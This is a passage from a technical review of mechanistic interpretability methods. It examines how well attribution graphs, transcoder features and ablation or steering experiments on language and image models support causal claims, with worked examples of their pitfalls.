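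The researchers found a circuit of 67 features for the classifier, read the texts that activated each one, and judged 55 of them irrelevant to the profession. After they removed these 55, accuracy on profession rose to 88.5%, and the match with gender fell to 54.0%, close to chance. For comparison, they removed the 55 features that mattered most for detecting gender in the balanced data. Identifying these features required labels that the main method did not use. Accuracy on profession was again 88.5%. Removing 55 neurons chosen in the same way raised it only to 75.5%.

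This is good evidence that the labels were at least partly right about the features' effects. But it doesn't support the edges, because the researchers could have removed the same 55 features without knowing how any of them were connected.

### How well a graph predicts perturbations

Ameisen and colleagues checked more systematically whether their graphs predict what happens in the 18-layer research model. On 20 prompts, they ablated every feature in the graph, one at a time, and measured how much the model's output changed. A feature's influence on the logit, summed over all paths, predicted the size of the change better than its direct edge to the logit did, which supports the use of multi-step paths. Both were better predictors than how active the feature was.

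They also compared the influence of one feature on another with how much ablating the first changed the activation of the second. The Spearman correlation averaged 0.72, so the order of the pairs by influence in the graph was roughly right. In the examples they plotted, few pairs had a large influence but no effect, or the reverse.

The researchers took absolute values, so the correlation does not test whether the graph gets the signs of the effects right. A graph in which one feature promotes another would get the same score if the real effect were suppression. A rank correlation also ignores the sizes of the effects beyond their order. Some of the pairs presumably have a direct edge, which nearly guarantees agreement, so the correlation for indirect effects alone might well be lower.

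A harder test perturbs a feature in both the original model and the local replacement model, then compares all the resulting changes. The researchers also used this test to compare CLTs with PLTs. One layer after the perturbation, the changes in the two models had a cosine similarity of about 0.8 and a normalised error of about 0.4. For the 10-million-feature CLT, the appendix reports cosines of 0.6 to 0.8 (angles of about 53 to 37 degrees) across different layers and kinds of perturbation.

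The two measures are related. If $c$ is the cosine and the predicted change is $r$ times as long as the true one, the squared error divided by the squared length of the true change is

$$1 + r^2 - 2rc$$

With $c = 0.8$ and $r = 1$, the error is 0.4. So one layer after the perturbation, the replacement model seems to get the size of the change about right and its direction somewhat wrong. If the predicted change had the same direction but were three times too long, the error would be 5.2. Predicting no change would give an error of 1.

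The errors compounded over several layers. The direction became gradually less accurate, while the size could become badly wrong. Larger dictionaries reconstructed the model's ordinary activity better, but their errors were slightly worse in direction and much worse in size. The researchers suspect that the errors in size arise because the local replacement model freezes the numbers used for normalisation. The original model divides a larger stream by a larger number, which keeps a perturbation from growing without limit.

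These results limit how far a reader can trust a long path. An edge may be accurate enough to predict the next step even if the whole path predicts the final effect poorly. Ameisen and colleagues say that the results seem at odds with the success of the experiments in their case studies, most of which tested rougher predictions.

### Choosing the group, the layer and the strength

In the case studies, the researchers usually perturbed supernodes and checked whether other supernodes and the output changed in the expected direction. In the addition graph for 36 + 59, for example, one pathway computes the last digit and another the approximate size of the sum. Suppressing the features for a final 6 or a final 9 weakened the whole last-digit pathway and left the other mostly intact. Suppressing the features for approximate size did the opposite. If the graph had mixed up the two pathways, the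 experiment would probably have shown it.

The exact answers were less consistent. With the 6 suppressed, Haiku answered 98, which keeps the tens digit of the correct answer, 95, and ends in 8, as 9 + 9 does. By the same logic, suppressing the 9 should have produced 92, since 6 + 6 ends in 2, but Haiku answered 91.

Several choices make such experiments easier to pass, including intervening on a group of features at once. In the acronym graph, the supernode for writing a D has six features. If reversing all six has the predicted effect, only one or two may be responsible, and the edges of the others could still be wrong.

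The strength of the intervention also matters. Setting a feature to zero was often too weak to change the output, so the researchers usually set it to the negative of its original activation, which changes the stream twice as much. Doing this to the supernode for writing an A in the second position had only a minor effect on the final score. Multiplying its activation by −5, a change six times as large as switching it off, had a larger effect. When adding features that had been inactive, the researchers often used activations well above the usual range. They think large changes are necessary because their features capture each mechanism only partly. That is plausible, but a large enough change might also produce an effect through a connection that hardly matters at ordinary strength.

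The researchers also have to choose the last layer in which they hold the changed MLP outputs fixed. The features for "Analytics", for example, act mainly through other groups in layer 13 and later, and these groups couldn't respond if the outputs were held fixed beyond those layers. But the researchers tried a range of layers and reported the one with the greatest effect on the output, which tends to overstate the effect. Even in pure noise with a standard deviation of 1, the largest of ten independent measurements is about 1.5 on average. The bias here is probably smaller because neighbouring layers give similar results, but it always favours the graph.

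If only the direction counts, a graph that predicts a fall of 2.8 has succeeded even if the largest fall in any layer is 0.3. Ameisen and colleagues concede that their validation is "very coarse" and that the graphs make much finer predictions than these experiments can test. One could reduce the problem by choosing the layer on one set of prompts and measuring the effect on another, or by comparing the result with that of randomly chosen features, with the layer chosen in the same way.

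### Conditions set before the experiment

Hanna and Ameisen leave less room for interpretation by defining what a feature must do to count as planning. A representation of a future word must cause the model to produce that word later and to choose earlier words that fit it. For example, in the sentence "The capital of Texas is Austin", a model may represent Austin as soon as it reads "Texas", and may need that representation to say "Austin" later. By their definition, this is planning only if the representation also causes the model to say "is". It probably doesn't, since predicting "is" doesn't require knowing the capital.

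They also selected the features by a rule that a program could apply to every prompt. For a prompt such as "Someone who handles financial records is", a feature counted as relevant to planning if it was active on the last word and either promoted "accountant" (or the beginning of it) or had "accountant" in at least five of the ten texts that activated it most strongly.

Setting these features to zero made "an" less likely where the Qwen-3 models had correctly predicted it. Multiplying the features by five made "an" much more likely where the models had wrongly predicted "a". Predictions hardly changed on prompts that called for "a". Setting random active features to zero occasionally did some harm, but amplifying random features did not help.

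Hanna and Ameisen also tested whether the planning features act through the graph's intermediate features for articles. The "accountant" feature might instead promote "an" directly. When they changed the planning features and froze all the others, the effects were much weaker, and amplifying the planning features hurt as often as it helped. Most of the effect therefore passes through later MLP layers. Freezing all the features in those layers is nearly the same as freezing the layers themselves, so this conclusion doesn't depend much on how the dictionary divides the layers into features. For the same reason, the experiment doesn't show that the features labelled "say a/an" are the right units.

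The definition also excluded some behaviour that looks like planning. Larger Qwen-3 models rhymed in more than half of the couplets they completed, and their circuits contained features for the rhyme. But these features had little effect on the words leading up to the rhyme, so the models met only the first condition.

### Graphs compared with simpler ways of choosing features

An intervention can succeed even if the graph did not improve the choice of features, so a fair comparison lets a simpler method change the same number of features. *DifFRACT* makes this comparison for FLUX.1, an image-generating model. In one experiment, the aim was to overcome the model's colour prior, its tendency to give an object its usual colour. Changing features picked from the graph succeeded more often than changing the target feature alone. It also destroyed the object less often than changing the same number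 of features picked because they were active together with the target.

Judges chose from a fixed list of answers without knowing which change had produced each image. Ten experiments used this procedure, five of them with three judges each. The search for cases was exploratory and involved inspecting about 2,000 features and building 150 graphs, but graphs were kept if they suggested a testable hypothesis, whether or not the intervention later worked.

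The tests measure changes in the final image, but each graph explains only one feature at one step of image generation, and the graphs cover only the first 16 of the model's 57 blocks. A change in the final image shows that the selected features matter, but their effect passes through another 41 blocks that no graph describes.

Friedman and Song (2026), in *Circuit-Diff*, compared graphs before and after a known change to the model. They edited the weights of Gemma 2 2B to alter one fact, such as moving the Eiffel Tower from Paris to Rome, and traced the same prompt in both versions with the same CLT. They then took the features that had appeared or disappeared and changed them in the unedited model, to see whether this would promote the new answer or suppress the old one. (The CLT has 426,000 features, or about 16,000 per layer. This would fit the Gemma graph of the Dallas prompt discussed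 earlier, whose feature numbers were all below 16,000.)

Single features rarely had much effect. Changing the top 5% as a group had these effects on the answer's score, measured relative to the average over the vocabulary:

| Features changed | New answer | Old answer |
|---|---|---|
| Those that appeared or disappeared after the edit | +9.98 | −42.4 |
| The same number with the most influence in the graph | +5.90 | −41.3 |

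Both groups did better than groups of the same size chosen at random or by activation. A feature's influence in the ordinary graph was therefore about as good a guide to suppressing the old answer as the comparison of two graphs. When Friedman and Song kept only features that had changed more than on unrelated prompts, influence was the better guide (−35.3 against −24.8).

Each group was tested at its own best strength and layer, as in the experiments of Ameisen and colleagues, but here this included the rival groups. The strengths were extreme, though. When a word's score falls by 42 relative to another word's, its odds relative to that word fall by a factor of about $10^{18}$.

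The edit also lowered the quality of the graphs on prompts about the edited fact, where the replacement score typically fell by about 0.3. The score hardly changed on prompts about other subjects. The CLT's features no longer described the altered computation, and the error nodes accounted for what the features missed. The score can therefore reveal a change in the model when the dictionary reconstructs the changed computation badly.

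### A direction that works but is not in use

Suppose the subject of a sentence is singular or plural, and the residual stream holds three numbers. The first, $c$, is 1 for singular and −1 for plural, but nothing later reads it. The second, $d$, is always 0 on ordinary text, but the output layer would respond to it if it ever changed. The third, $e$, is also 1 or −1, and the model really does use it. The score for a singular verb is

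$$m = e + 2d$$

A researcher who doesn't know this tests the direction $(0.71, 0.71, 0)$, a mixture of $c$ and $d$. On ordinary text it separates singular from plural perfectly, because it picks up $c$. On a singular sentence the stream is $(1, 0, 1)$ and the score is 1. The researcher then sets the stream's value along this direction to its value in a plural sentence. This changes the stream to $(0, -1, 1)$ and the score to $1 - 2 = -1$, the same score as for a plural subject.

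Ablation is misleading too. Removing the direction changes the stream to $(0.5, -0.5, 1)$ and lowers the score to 0. The direction therefore tracks the property, removing the direction eliminates the preference, and reversing it reverses the answer, yet the model never uses the direction on ordinary text. Makelov and colleagues warned in 2023 that a steered direction can work in this way. Testing the parts separately would reveal the problem, because changing $c$ alone has no effect, and changing $d$ alone works only by giving it a value it never normally has.

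Training discourages dictionary features from writing along $d$, because the true value along $d$ is 0 and a feature that writes there adds an error whenever it is active. This protection is only partial, since real dictionaries have sizeable errors. The SAEs from the previous section with mostly random writing directions did as well as fully trained ones at making a model place Paris in Japan, so a successful edit is weak evidence that a feature's direction is right.

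Shi and colleagues describe a related case in which it is hard to tell which way the evidence points. Engels and colleagues found that some models represent days of the week and months in a circle. In Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B, replacing only the activity in the plane of the circle had most of the effect of replacing the whole layer. The result shows that the plane carries enough information to change the answer, but not that the model calculates with a circle. A similar circle can arise when a network compresses twelve correlated features into a small space. GPT-2 small also has clear circles, although it answered only 8 of 49 questions about days correctly.

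### Compensation and pairwise ablation

An intervention can also fail even when the edge is real. If one feature is turned off, previously inactive features may partly replace its effect, which Ameisen and colleagues call self-correction. Several parts of the model may also perform the same function at once, like the six redundant neurons in Llama that promote vowels after "an".

*Pairwise ablation* can distinguish backup from a chain of causes. Researchers remove two features separately and then together. If $\Delta_A$, $\Delta_B$ and $\Delta_{AB}$ are the resulting falls in the output score, the interaction is

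$$\Delta_{AB} - \Delta_A - \Delta_B$$

It is zero if the two features contribute separately, positive if each can stand in for the other, and negative if one acts through the other. In the Dallas graph, removing the Texas feature lowers the logit by 2.8, removing the Austin feature lowers it by 3.0, and removing both lowers it by 4.0. The interaction is −1.8, which matches the strength of the edge from Texas to Austin. If the same experiment in the original model gave an interaction near zero, the edge would probably be false, even if each feature mattered by itself. (When removing both, one has to recalculate the Austin feature after removing Texas, and subtract only what is left of it.)

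In the addition experiment in Llama described earlier, removing both groups of features lowered accuracy by about 45 percentage points more than the two separate losses combined. This large positive interaction is consistent with backup. A hundred features form 4,950 pairs, so researchers would have to concentrate on the edges that matter most to their explanation.

### What replaces the ablated part

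Ablation replaces one value with another, and the result can depend on the replacement researchers choose. Suppose the preference for the right verb is $m = gx$, where $x$ is 1 for singular and −1 for plural, and $g$ is 2 on every sentence. A circuit contains only $x$. If researchers replace $g$ with its average, $g$ stays at 2 and the circuit's faithfulness is 1. If they replace $g$ with zero, the preference disappears and the faithfulness is 0.

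Both results are correct, but the two methods test different things. Replacing activations with their averages shows which parts of the model distinguish one sentence from another within the task, while setting them to zero also removes whatever all the sentences have in common. Marks and colleagues use a separate average for each position in the sentence, so a feature that marks the start of a relative clause in every example would keep its usual value even if it were left out of the circuit. The circuit could then score well without including any feature that recognises the clause.

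Averages can also create states that the model never encounters. If a feature is 1 in half of the sentences and −1 in the other half, its average of 0 occurs in none of them. Taking values from another prompt avoids this for a single feature, but mixing values from two prompts may still produce an unusual combination. Ameisen and colleagues cite work by Miller and colleagues, who found that faithfulness scores are highly sensitive to apparently minor changes in the ablation method. The tests on known circuits by Geng and colleagues, described earlier, showed that such a change can even favour the wrong circuit. A score therefore means little without a description of what replaced the missing parts, and a claim is safer if it holds under several methods.

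### Which artifacts interventions can detect

Interventions are best at detecting false edges. If a graph shows A affecting C through B, and suppressing A weakens B but leaves C unchanged, the edge from B to C is doubtful. Compensation could still mask a real effect, and a pairwise test would help rule this out.

A skipped step is harder to detect. In the XOR network, one CLT feature recognises a combination of inputs and writes $e$, $h$ and $i$ directly, although the network computes $i$ from $e$ and $h$. Removing everything this feature writes still makes the expression false, as the graph predicts. To detect the skipped step, researchers would have to remove $e$ and $h$ before the second layer reads them and let that layer respond, but the graph gives them no reason to do so. The steering test on the MIT licence has a similar limit, since changing verb-form features in Gemma's last layers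 provides little evidence about the steps before them.

A node that exists only in the dictionary can also pass an ablation test. When Olah's datapoint feature is active, it writes everything the original layer writes for that input, so removing it has the effect the graph predicts, even though the network computes the three values separately. Small changes to the input would reveal the difference between the feature and the network's computation, but ablating the feature on its own input does not.

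Arbitrary splits are perhaps the easiest to miss, because each dictionary's graph can pass tests along its own directions, as in the New York example. Shi and colleagues describe a case in which GPT-2 small has to work out which of two named people receives something. The order of the names has only two possible values, but it was spread over at least ten SAE features, each active on a small and mostly separate set of prompts. Each feature might pass an ablation test on its own prompts. To show that the split exists in the model itself, researchers would have to find that the ten features do different things, and Shi and colleagues found no study that had shown this.
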